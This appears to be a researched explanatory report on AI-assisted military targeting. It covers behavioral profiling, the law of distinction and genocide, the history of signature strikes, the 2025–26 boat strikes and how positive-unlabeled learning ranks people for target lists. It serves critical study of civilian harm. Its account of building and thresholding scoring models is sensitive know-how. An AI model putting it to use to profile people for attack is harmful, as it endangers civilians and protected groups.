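# AI target selection and the risk of killing people by group: behavioral profiling, protected groups and safeguards

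## How people become military targets and which groups the law protects

AI target selection is the use of software to propose whom or what an armed force should attack. Most such software is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets while a human formally decides. Some systems search images for vehicles or missile launchers. Others score people by comparing the calls, travel and contacts of a whole population with those of known fighters, and flag anyone whose patterns are similar enough. This is behavioral profiling, which means using patterns in people's behavior to infer what they are, such as fighters. It is particularly dangerous because fighters usually share a language, home districts and relatives with neighbors who do not fight, so a profile of the fighters may fit the neighbors too.

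Software-assisted targeting is now routine in at least one large military. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, U.S. forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The main targeting platform was Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a U.S. Air Force officer, Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude served as an added reasoning layer. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The strike totals do not separate people from buildings and equipment, so they show the pace of such targeting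 but not how much of it relies on profiles of individuals.

### From intelligence to strike

Western armed forces treat targeting as a repeating cycle. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* divides it into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff teach American officers nearly the same six. The sequence is more commonly called the kill chain, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence defines in *What is the kill chain* as running from detecting a target to assessing the outcome.

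*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by Airwars, uses an invented case to show what the cycle does to one person. It follows Christo, a 30-year-old man in a town from which his country's army has launched attacks on a neighboring state. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, criticizes these systems and wrote the story to expose their weak points, but it drew the technology from what advanced militaries now use.

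The neighboring state's military first gathers phone records, social media posts, camera footage and satellite images, and its algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity. One is a disused community center where unmarked trucks come and go. The military starts logging every phone that enters the site. Christo's phone is among them, and a text sent from it at the site includes the words "launching soon," according to translation software. The analyst on shift does not speak the regional dialect, and the translator is unavailable.

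The next step is to identify the phone's user and determine whether he belongs to the enemy army. Telecom records tie the phone to Christo. A scoring system has already rated the town's residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to that army, and the military treats a score of seven or more as membership. Christo has a seven. About 30 percent of his Facebook connections are in the army, he called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras recorded him near one of its bases three times. But it is his own country's army, so any resident with a brother or an old classmate in uniform would get some of the same points.

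The system then proposes him as a target, and an analyst has three minutes to accept or reject the proposal. The analyst looks at only part of the evidence and confirms. In NATO's procedure, such a proposal would only reach the candidate target list, which holds names that nobody has yet validated. Under the doctrine, the word "target" does not by itself mean that an attack would be lawful.

A validation board is supposed to check each proposed target against the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and international law, and to check that the sources behind the proposal are accurate and credible. The force commander chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. Approved targets go on the joint target list, while a separate no-strike list holds people and places that law or policy protects. Staff then choose weapons and estimate collateral damage, the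 unintended deaths and destruction that the attack might cause. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) cites press reports of an Israeli software system, Fire Factory, that calculates munition loads and assigns approved targets to aircraft and drones.

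The commander approves a final, prioritized list, which amounts to an order to attack. Before attacking, the force usually has to find the target again. Over the community center, a drone's vision software detects four figures loading crates and labels them military-aged males based on their size and gait. After the strike comes an assessment, which under NATO's doctrine covers the effect on the enemy and includes a way of tracking civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on civilian harm, considers this the neglected step. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Lewis argues that checking the decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it.

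An army follows the full targeting procedure only when it has time. NATO calls this deliberate targeting and uses a shorter procedure, dynamic targeting, for threats that come up during current operations, usually within a day. Software shifts work toward the shorter procedure. The head of U.S. Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Legal judgment and source checking don't speed up as much unless people do less of them.

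### Whom the law of war allows an army to attack

The central rule, called distinction, is that a party to a conflict may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. In wars between states, who counts as a fighter depends mostly on membership in the armed forces. Soldiers may be attacked unless they are medics or chaplains, have surrendered, or are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. Fighters are much harder to identify in armed groups without uniforms or public membership rolls. Guidance issued by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 recognizes two grounds for attacking a person in such a conflict. The first is membership in an organized armed group with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role as a fighter. The second is direct participation in hostilities, which exposes a civilian to attack only while it lasts. An act counts as direct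 participation if it meets three conditions: it is likely to cause military harm, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property; it causes that harm directly; and the person intends it to help one side against the other.

Planting a roadside bomb meets this test, but voting for the group's political wing, cooking for its members or being married to one does not. The United States takes a wider view of membership and accepts attacks on people who belong to a hostile armed group largely regardless of their job in it. Even under this view, sympathizing with the group or being related to a member does not amount to membership.

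A profile provides only indirect evidence of these grounds. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxy features that merely tend to accompany them. A uniform is also a proxy, though a very good one where armies enforce its use. Frequent changes of phone or membership in a chat group with a known militant are weak proxies, and a system has to combine many of them to infer much about anyone. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, written in 2016 about American analysis of phone records, warned that analysis of contacts could quietly replace the legal test for direct participation, which looks at what a person does, with a test of whom the person knows.

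The duty to verify is the main legal check on weak proxies. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilians. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, but Wolf considers the rule likely to be customary law, which would bind them anyway.

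Wolf divides verification into stages. An army decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, chooses a method and features for sorting people into that class, sorts them, and then identifies and locates the individuals it has selected. A failure at any stage can kill civilians. In 1999 NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building, and more care in deciding what counted as a military objective would not have prevented that. Wolf concludes that the duty to verify covers every stage, which seems right, since otherwise an army could lawfully be careless at one stage and undo the care it took at the others.

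The word "feasible" weakens the duty to take precautions. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Longer reviews mean fewer targets per analyst, and a stricter standard misses more real fighters. The attacker weighs these effects, usually in private, and can hardly do so properly without measuring how often the system is wrong.

These stages also help to explain two terms from the American drone campaigns. A personality strike is an attack on a specific, identified person. The legal case concerns that individual, and the crew must still confirm that the person on the screen is the intended target. A signature strike is an attack on people whose identities are unknown but whose behavior matches a pattern linked to fighters. The army has already judged a class of people to be lawful targets, and the crew must decide whether those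 in view belong to it. Scored databases combine the two approaches. They produce a name, as in a personality strike, but select it by matching a pattern, as in a signature strike. The best-known example is Lavender, the system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Wolf points out that existing procedures usually need either sorting or identification for a given target, while a system of this type needs both. Errors in sorting can therefore add to errors in identification.

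Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian." States have disagreed about how much this requires. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon long denied that any such legal presumption existed, arguing that it might require more certainty than war allows. It changed its position in 2023. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The update also added a separate section on the duty to verify targets. When the Pentagon announced the update, it stressed that the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

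No one has set a numerical limit on how much doubt the rule allows. NATO asks for "reasonable certainty" before an attack. The Red Cross, noting that many states object to a strict reading, asks for "sufficient indications to warrant an attack." This vagueness becomes a practical problem when a system scores people, because a score measures doubt. If any doubt protected Christo, even a score of nine out of ten could never justify killing him. If some doubt is tolerable, whoever sets the cut-off decides how much for everyone in the database.

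### Protected groups and the crime of genocide

The law of war protects civilians whoever they are. The Genocide Convention of 1948 protects groups, but only if they are a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group." Political movements and armed groups are not on the list. The Convention names five acts: killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrator acts with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" the group "as such."

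The words "as such" mean that the perpetrator chooses victims because they belong to the group and aims to destroy that group. Unlawful attacks can therefore kill very large numbers of civilians without being genocide, while a much smaller killing can qualify if the perpetrator has that intent. The case law on how courts infer intent from conduct is difficult.

Three versions of Christo's case can help distinguish the categories. Suppose he speaks the dialect of an ethnic minority, most of the minority live in the district around the community center, and the enemy army recruits heavily there.

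In one version, Christo drives relief supplies, and the soldiers he phoned are his cousins. The military believes he is a fighter and kills him. This is a mistaken attack on a civilian. Whether it is unlawful depends on whether those responsible took the precautions available to them, but they would have called it off had they known he was a civilian.

In another version, the military has told its drone crews to treat every man of fighting age who enters the district as an enemy, so they would treat Christo as one whatever he was doing. The order itself is at fault, even though the crews apply it to him correctly, because age, sex and location do not make anyone a fighter. This is an attack on a category of people, and it violates the principle of distinction. The commanders might still only want to win the district, and might stop as soon as the enemy army left.

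In the third version, the commanders want to destroy the minority as a group, and they use the scoring system because it is a convenient way to get names and addresses. The strike on Christo is then an act of genocide, even though his score, the missile and the drone footage could be identical in all three versions.

Real attacks are hard to sort for this reason. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. U.S. officials confirmed American involvement to several news outlets, and press accounts blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If those accounts are right, the strike was a mistake, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026. In Syria in 2019, a strike on a vehicle killed two of the three men inside. The survivor said they were farm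 workers on their way home. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never published the results of a second review.

Neither case suggests an attack on a people. The harder problem lies between the second and third versions of Christo's story. An order that names an ethnic group is easy to recognize, but a profile based on districts, dialects, phone contacts and family ties can select largely the same people without naming the group. The result would be collective targeting, which is violence against people for belonging to a group, whatever they did individually, and it could happen without anyone choosing it. A profile of fighters could become, in effect, a profile of a people if an army defined the enemy too broadly at the start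 or trained its software on features that a whole community shares. It could also happen if the army lowered the cut-off when the list of targets ran short, or gave reviewers too little time to notice who was on the list.

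## Signature strikes: attacking unidentified people for how they behave

In early 2008 President George W. Bush loosened the rules for CIA drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, where Al Qaeda and the Taliban had taken refuge. Until then the agency had to confirm that it had found a particular militant leader. *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, by Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the new rules let operators hit a convoy that looked like one carrying such leaders, provided they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Bush lowered the threshold again that summer, to what one administration official called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard."

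The CIA killed unidentified people because of who they were with as early as November 2002, when one of its drones destroyed a car in Yemen carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the Al Qaeda cell that had bombed the USS Cole. Zenko calls this a signature strike, which is not quite right, because the CIA was targeting al-Harithi by name and an analyst had recognized his voice on an intercepted call. But the missile also killed five other men whom the CIA had not identified, and for them it was enough to be men in that car. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," a U.S. official said.

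### What counted as a signature, and who approved

Some signatures were based on what a drone's camera could see. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director when the campaign expanded, recalled in *To keep America safe, embrace drone warfare* (2016) watching training camps where men jumped off motorbikes and fired at simulated targets. Other signatures were based on a person's contacts. According to *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (Engel and Windrem, 2013), analysts tracked an unknown person's visits, meetings, phone calls and emails, and compared them with those of other people linked to the same places and conversations. The American SKYNET program applied the same idea with software that scored phone users in Pakistan.

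Men rehearsing an ambush on motorbikes are probably fighters, but much drone footage is more ambiguous. Some State Department officials complained to the White House that the CIA's criteria were too lax. Becker and Shane (2012), in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, report the joke that the agency would take three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp. Skeptics also pointed out that men loading fertilizer onto a truck could be bomb makers or farmers.

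Barack Obama seems to have learned what a signature strike was only after becoming president. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, cited by Zenko, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there" with links to terrorist activity, but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me," but he let the practice continue in Pakistan.

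The approval process suited named targets better than unnamed ones. For Yemen and Somalia, more than a hundred officials met by video to review suspects' biographies and challenge the evidence, and approving a name could take five or six sessions. The CIA ran a smaller and more secretive process for Pakistan. Obama signed off on every strike in Yemen and Somalia, but in Pakistan only on the more complex and risky ones, about a third of the total. He wanted to decide personally whenever the CIA lacked "near certainty" that no civilian would die. In most cases, the agency therefore judged both whether the men on the screen were militants and whether the case was doubtful enough to send to the president.

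Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes in Yemen. The first strike there under his presidency, in December 2009, killed its intended target along with two neighboring families, and left cluster bombs that killed more people later. When commanders pressed for signature strikes, he told them the United States was not going to war with Yemen. By the spring of 2012 he had changed his mind. An Al Qaeda affiliate was seizing territory in Yemen, and signature strikes in Pakistan were killing many suspected terrorists, including some whose presence the CIA had not been sure of beforehand.

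The Yemen strikes had a new name, "terrorist attack disruption strikes." Officials told Becker and Shane that these had tighter criteria and required evidence of a threat to the United States. Klaidman said the name changed because "signature strike" had become pejorative. Both accounts may be true, but the government kept the criteria secret, and Zenko wrote in 2012 that outsiders could confirm only the change of name.

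### Heller's two tests

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued that whether such strikes are lawful depends on the signature. In a lecture summarized by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he said a targeted killing on foreign soil needs two justifications, one for violating the other state's territory and one for taking the person's life. Self-defense may justify violating the territory, but self-defense against an armed group does not justify the killing. In an armed conflict, the killing must comply with the law of war, including the principle of distinction.

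Heller breaks this requirement into two tests. The first is whether the signature is legally sufficient, meaning that a person who really is behaving this way is a lawful target. The second is whether the attacker had enough evidence that the person was behaving this way. A strike is lawful only if it passes both. Heller applies the tests to several of the 14 or more signatures that the United States reportedly used.

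Transporting weapons is enough to legally justify a strike, but merely carrying one is not, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. Being in a known Al Qaeda compound is also enough, but if people use the compound mainly for civilian purposes, an army may attack it only while someone is using it for military purposes.

Heller rejects strikes on military-age men in an area of known terrorist activity, on people who "consort" with known militants, and on groups of armed men traveling in trucks through areas under Al Qaeda control. The UCLA summary attributes these rejections to a lack of evidence, but the better explanation seems to be that these characteristics don't make someone a lawful target, even when they are proven. If an analyst proved that a man is 25 and lives in North Waziristan, the man would still not be a lawful target. *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), Heller's article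 on the subject, concludes that some signature strikes violate distinction as a matter of law, while others require evidence that the United States was unlikely to have.

Heller accepts "facilitating" terrorism as a signature if it means guiding an armed group, supplying ammunition during fighting or gathering military intelligence in enemy territory, but not if it means recruitment, propaganda, financing, or giving fighters food and lodging. Officials also struggled with the word. At one of the video meetings, a participant asked whether opening a gate for someone to drive through would make him an Al Qaeda facilitator. If providing food and lodging counts, much of a village where militants have settled could qualify, since people there rent them rooms and sell them food, sometimes without much choice.

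The second test is harder to apply from outside, because international law sets no agreed level of certainty and the United States released neither its signatures nor its evidence. Heller doubted that it usually had enough evidence. He argued that analysts would need to track a person over time with intercepts and informants to confirm that the person belonged to an armed group, and that they were unlikely to do this for a low-ranking fighter. He also thought the tribal areas would yield few intercepts or informants, but Reuters' *The drone affair* (2010) describes Pakistani informants and intelligence officers helping to select targets, and U.S. officials said they could not have found many of the militants otherwise. This help also meant that some judgments about who was a militant depended on people whose reliability outsiders could not check.

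### What the death counts show

Heller believed that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks, partly because of a Reuters figure he cites in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris. Reuters reported that only 8 percent of the roughly 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid- to high-level organizers. That is consistent with Reuters' statement that the CIA had killed about 12 low-level fighters for every mid- to high-level leader.

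Heller uses the 8 percent figure as a measure of whether targets were identified, but it measures their rank. Analysts may know a foot soldier's name, and a strike may kill a commander they did not know was there. A U.S. official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. A former senior intelligence official told Engel and Windrem that as many as half of the strikes at the height of the Pakistan campaign, in 2009 and 2010, were signature strikes, which is a large share but not a vast majority.

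The total of 500, which came from unnamed U.S. officials, is also uncertain. The officials put civilian deaths at fewer than 30, but Reuters' own count was nearly 850 dead in at least 110 strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Drone strikes killed 500 militants* (2010). If that count is more accurate, the 40 or so leaders were under 5 percent of the dead. The Washington Post found a similar pattern in 2010. By independent estimates, drones killed at least 581 militants in Pakistan that year, but only two were on a U.S. list of most-wanted terrorists, Dawn reported.

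None of this makes the strikes unlawful, since an army may kill foot soldiers in an armed conflict. But it matters how many of the dead were fighters at all, and official and independent figures differ widely. Engel and Windrem reviewed classified records of 114 strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan from September 2010 to October 2011. In 26 of the strikes, which caused about a quarter of the deaths, the CIA could describe the dead only as "other militants," a label it used when it could not determine their affiliation. Yet the records list only one of the roughly 600 people killed as a civilian.

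In 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gave a higher figure. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) estimates that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, excluding those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Independent estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ran from just over 200 to slightly more than 900. The government argued that it had intelligence the independent groups lacked and that militants spread false reports. The groups relied heavily on press accounts from places that few reporters could visit, so their figures deserve caution too. ODNI's totals do not separate signature strikes from personality strikes, so they cannot be used to work out how often a signature was wrong.

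### Counting military-age men as combatants

Part of the gap may come from how the government classified the dead. Becker and Shane reported in 2012 that Obama had accepted a method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials called this simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior Al Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. Others in the administration were troubled enough to complain to the White House, and one said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

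A rule like this hides the mistakes it causes. Suppose a strike on a suspicious gathering kills six fighters and four farmers. The signature was wrong about four of them, but the rule records all ten as militants, so the signature appears to have worked perfectly. Correcting the record would require evidence about the farmers, but their relatives live in a remote district and have no obvious way to present it to an agency running a covert campaign. The next analyst who considers a similar gathering will see a good record for the signature, and any software trained on those records would treat the farmers as examples of fighters.

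Errors are most likely to show up when the people killed are women or children, whom the rule does not cover. The one civilian in the records that Engel and Windrem saw was the wife or girlfriend of an Al Qaeda leader.

A strike on March 17, 2011, shows how the rule could work in practice. U.S. officials said the group it hit was heavily armed and behaved like militants linked to Al Qaeda. Villagers and Pakistani officials said the strike hit a jirga, a community meeting, where local people were negotiating with a few militants over mining rights. By their account, 38 non-combatants died. The classified records list 20 to 22 dead, all "other militants." A former U.S. official confirmed that it was a signature strike. An American human rights advocate who had interviewed villagers supported their version, despite generally doubting Pakistani claims of widespread civilian deaths. Even in that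 version, militants were at the meeting, so the signature may have identified them correctly but also included everyone who was talking to them.

The evidence for the rule is disputed, and the officials who described it were anonymous. When Heller criticized the rule in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes*, readers objected that nobody had produced a document and that a method for assessing deaths after a strike need not govern the choice of targets before it. ODNI later denied that the government deemed all military-age men near a target to be combatants. It added that its count of non-combatants included people whose status it could not establish, the reverse of the reported rule.

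But two later reports support Becker and Shane. Officials told Engel and Windrem that the CIA moved a dead person out of the combatant category only if a preponderance of evidence showed that the person was a civilian. According to ProPublica, the source of leaked military documents on Afghanistan described the same practice. Those documents cover five months in which strikes killed about 200 people, only 35 of them intended targets. ODNI's denial is also compatible with these accounts if it means only that the presumption had exceptions. Most likely, the practice existed around 2011, and the government had softened or abandoned it by 2016, at least for its published figures.

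The category "military-age male" also appears to have affected decisions to fire. Hayden's article opens with a dialogue that he calls representative of many missions. An official orders a bomb dropped on a guesthouse and asks about a smaller building nearby, which Al Qaeda sometimes uses and which is probably empty. If military-age males come out of it after the explosion, the official says, "Kill them." Zenko found a precedent in Colin Powell's memoir of Vietnam, where soldiers shortened the phrase to MAM. A helicopter pilot who spotted a possible MAM would fire in front of him, treat any movement as hostile intent, and aim the next burst at him. In both cases the attacker provokes the behavior and then treats it as a reason to kill, though anyone might run from gunfire or leave a building after a bomb explodes nearby.

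Zenko notes that soldiers collecting biometric data in parts of Afghanistan treated every male between 15 and 70 as being of fighting age. A rule based on age, sex and location can also select mostly one ethnic group, depending on where an army applies it. Nearly everyone in Pakistan's tribal areas is Pashtun, so nearly every local man whom the rule classed as a combatant would have been Pashtun. There is no sign that the United States wanted to destroy the Pashtuns, whereas the Bosnian Serb forces who killed Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 were attacking Bosniaks as a people.

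### The case for signature strikes

Defenders of signature strikes argue that armies have never needed to know the names of the soldiers they shoot at, because they can identify them by uniform. Al Qaeda and the Taliban wore no uniforms, so the United States had to identify their fighters by behavior, and requiring names, they say, would have rewarded those fighters for hiding among civilians. Hayden called the strikes "legitimate acts of war against an armed enemy" and said that in war it is regrettably necessary to kill foot soldiers too. Dennis Blair, a former Director of National Intelligence, compared the decision to that of a Marine under fire who must shoot back without knowing who fired.

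The fighters in the tribal areas were also attacking American troops across the border in Afghanistan. A senior White House official told Engel and Windrem that "force protection" was a big part of the rationale for strikes in that theater. An official quoted by Becker and Shane argued that Al Qaeda was too insular and paranoid for innocent people to be involved in its operations, and that neighbors do not hitch rides to the border on trucks full of guns and bombs.

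Hayden insisted that the strikes were not indiscriminate and that the data behind them was "near encyclopedic." The strongest support for him comes from letters written in 2010, which American forces captured in Osama bin Laden's house. In them, one of bin Laden's lieutenants complained that 20 fighters had died in one place because they had gathered for a holiday against orders. Others proposed cutting back operations to move around less. Villagers interviewed for an Associated Press investigation of ten strikes also gave the defense some support, saying that about 70 percent of the dead were militants. But the rest were civilians or tribal police, in a period when the CIA, according to Airwars, claimed to have killed no non-combatants for well over a year.

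The argument about uniforms seems to justify killing fighters whose names are unknown, but only if the signature identifies fighters about as reliably as a uniform does. A truck carrying bombs toward the border might meet that standard, but a meeting attended by a few militants does not. Zenko, in *Evaluating Michael Hayden's Defense of CIA Drone Strikes*, averaged the counts of three monitoring groups and estimated that 144 of the 532 people killed in strikes Hayden authorized, or 27 percent, were civilians. The estimate covers all drone strikes under Hayden, not just signature strikes, and has the usual weaknesses of independent counts. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the data was encyclopedic.

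Using drones to protect troops was also hard to reconcile with officials' public claim that drones killed only Al Qaeda members and associates who posed an imminent threat to the American homeland. In *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*, Zenko argues that Obama in effect dropped this claim in May 2013 by acknowledging that strikes in Pakistan protected troops in Afghanistan. Protecting troops is an ordinary military purpose, but it makes targets of far more people than a list of terrorist plotters would.

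### The boat strikes since 2025

On September 2, 2025, U.S. forces began killing people on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the death toll at 248 or more after a strike on December 5, 2026. Counts differ slightly. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that after the previous strike, on November 30, the Associated Press had counted at least 246 deaths and UPI at least 249. It was the 73rd attack the military had disclosed.

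Officials have contradicted each other about whether they know who is aboard. In October 2025, Pentagon officials briefed members of Congress, including Representative Sara Jacobs. She told The Intercept that the officials said they did not need to identify individuals before a strike, only to show a connection to a "designated terrorist organization" or an affiliate (*Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*, 2025). The list of these organizations was secret, and Jacobs believed it included dozens.

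About a month later, the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, went much further, saying, "Our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are," as quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It "Absolutely" Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025). Representative Chrissy Houlahan, who sits on the House intelligence committee, asked her to show Congress the proof, and Wilson did not respond to the outlet's questions. Her claim would be compatible with the earlier statement if she meant only that the military knew which group a boat was working for. In announcing the latest strikes, the military called the dead "narco-terrorists" and cited "confirmed intelligence" about the boats. The only other grounds it gave were that the boats were fast and on known smuggling routes.

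The first legal dispute is over whether the United States is at war. The Trump administration holds that the country is in an armed conflict with the listed organizations and is acting in self-defense. The White House has called the strikes lawful, citing opioid deaths at home, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025). Most outside specialists disagree. Corn and Watkin (2025), in *Attacking Drug Boats*, call both claims "inherently defective" and describe the legal condemnation as nearly unanimous. Without an armed conflict, human rights law applies, and it allows a state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life and when no lesser means would suffice. Suspicion of a crime is not enough, and the Coast Guard can stop a boat and arrest the crew. WOLA, a human rights group focused on Latin America, calls the strikes murder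 under American law.

Even if the administration were right about the armed conflict, Heller's first test would still be a problem. Common Dreams reported that in a December 2025 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to sink anyone who works for one of the listed organizations and carries drugs toward the United States by boat. Smuggling may pay for an armed group's weapons, but Heller counts financing among the activities that do not make someone a lawful target. The broader American view of membership would not settle the matter either, because a hired boatman can have a "connection" to an affiliate without being a member of any group. Just Security also raises the question of whether the people or the drugs aboard were ever lawful targets.

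In the first attack, U.S. forces hit the boat and then, forty-one minutes later, fired again at two survivors clinging to the wreckage, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so the second strike would need its own justification even in a real armed conflict. The White House confirmed that strike and said it was lawful.

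Survivors also provide a rare chance to check the intelligence, because a court could test the evidence against them. Three people were known to have survived the strikes by the end of October 2025, and the United States prosecuted none of them. Jacobs said the briefers admitted they could not meet the burden of proof to hold or try survivors of one attack. She and other officials thought the government might not want to expose secret sources for the sake of minor smugglers. That would explain the lack of trials, but it would also keep anyone outside the government from finding out how often the intelligence was wrong.

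## How a behavioral profile is learned and how the cut-off sets the length of the list

Officials could state most of the drone-war signatures in words, such as armed men riding in trucks through territory that Al Qaeda controlled. Software can score people by their resemblance to known fighters without anyone writing a signature down. This makes it hard to apply Heller's first test, which is whether a signature describes a lawful target.

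### From known members to a ranked list

The process starts with known members, usually people whom intelligence officers have identified by other means. For them and for everyone else, software turns raw records into features, which are numbers or categories that describe behavior. Examples are how many cell towers a phone connected to last month, how often its owner changed handsets and how many nights it spent in another city. Features don't include the reason for the behavior, so a courier who visits Lahore every other week and makes few calls can have nearly the same features as a cloth trader with a supplier there.

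The software then measures how closely each person resembles the known members. The simplest method averages the known members' features and calculates how far each person is from that average. A more flexible method, the random forest, combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. Both methods depend on smoothness, which *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes as the assumption that similar examples probably belong to the same class. This assumption is unreliable where fighters live among civilians.

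Everyone is ranked by score, and the army flags people above a cut-off it chooses. Colonel Yoav, an Israeli officer in charge of data science and AI at the intelligence unit 8200, described a similar process in a lecture. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that his unit's analysts "rank results and determine thresholds," use feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm, and then locate the targets through classified digital platforms.

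### Learning without any known civilians

Most classification software learns from examples of both classes. A spam filter, for instance, needs messages that people have marked as spam and others marked as legitimate. An army knows of some fighters, but it seldom has a list of people it has investigated and found not to be fighters. Its only other examples come from the rest of the population, a large group that includes an unknown number of fighters.

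Positive-unlabeled learning trains a model on some known members of a group and a population whose membership is unknown. The same problem comes up with medical records, where a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may not have the disease, or may have it but never have seen a doctor.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, pointed out that nobody can solve this problem without some assumption about how the known members came to be known. The usual assumption is that they are a random draw from all members. Every member, whatever his behavior, then has the same chance, c, of being on the known list, and a simple relation holds for a person with any given set of features:

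chance of being a known member = c × chance of being a member

Suppose an army knows a random fifth of the fighters, so that c is 0.2. If a man's behavior indicates a 50 percent chance that he is a fighter, there is a 10 percent chance that he is on the known list. Software trained to tell the known fighters from everyone else will estimate the 10 percent, and dividing by 0.2 recovers the 50 percent. If the army only wants a ranking, it can skip this step, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order.

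Elkan and Noto tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew every true answer, and estimated c at 0.193 when its real value was 0.2. They also tried it on a database of proteins. They could check those results because earlier work had identified by hand 348 proteins in the unlabeled set that belonged to the class they were looking for. An army that wanted to check its model this way would have to investigate a large sample of people it had no particular reason to suspect.

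Without such a check, an analyst cannot tell whether a million people with no label include few fighters or many whom the army has failed to find. Bekker and Davis explain that the data fits both possibilities, so estimating the base rate takes a further assumption, for example that members and non-members never look alike. They also show that, if the known members are a random draw, an analyst can estimate what share of members the model finds, but cannot calculate precision directly from the data. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are members, and it is the figure that matters most to the people on the list.

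### When the known members are the people already under surveillance

Known fighters are rarely a random sample. They are the ones who used a tapped phone, lived near an informant or belonged to a cell that a prisoner described. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe that most data of this kind has a similar bias, because people label the examples that are easier to obtain or more obvious. They replace the constant c with a propensity score, which is each member's own chance of being known, given his features.

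Identifying a larger share of fighters in one area than in another can change who ranks higher. In a hypothetical case, two districts have 100 fighters each, and the army has identified 40 in the north, where it has informants, but only four in the south. A northern man with a 2 percent chance of being a fighter has a 0.8 percent chance of being a known one, while a southern man with a 10 percent chance of being a fighter has only a 0.4 percent chance of being known. Software trained in the usual way ranks people by their chance of being a known fighter, so it will rank the northerner higher, although the southerner is five times as likely to be a fighter. Most of the false alarms will also be in the north, and if the districts differ in ethnicity, one group will suffer more of the errors.

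Bias does less damage if the army finds the most obvious fighters first. The scores will be wrong, but Bekker and Davis show that they can still rank people in the right order. The ranking goes wrong when a fighter's chance of being known to the army depends on something other than how much he or she looks like a fighter, such as where the army has placed its informants.

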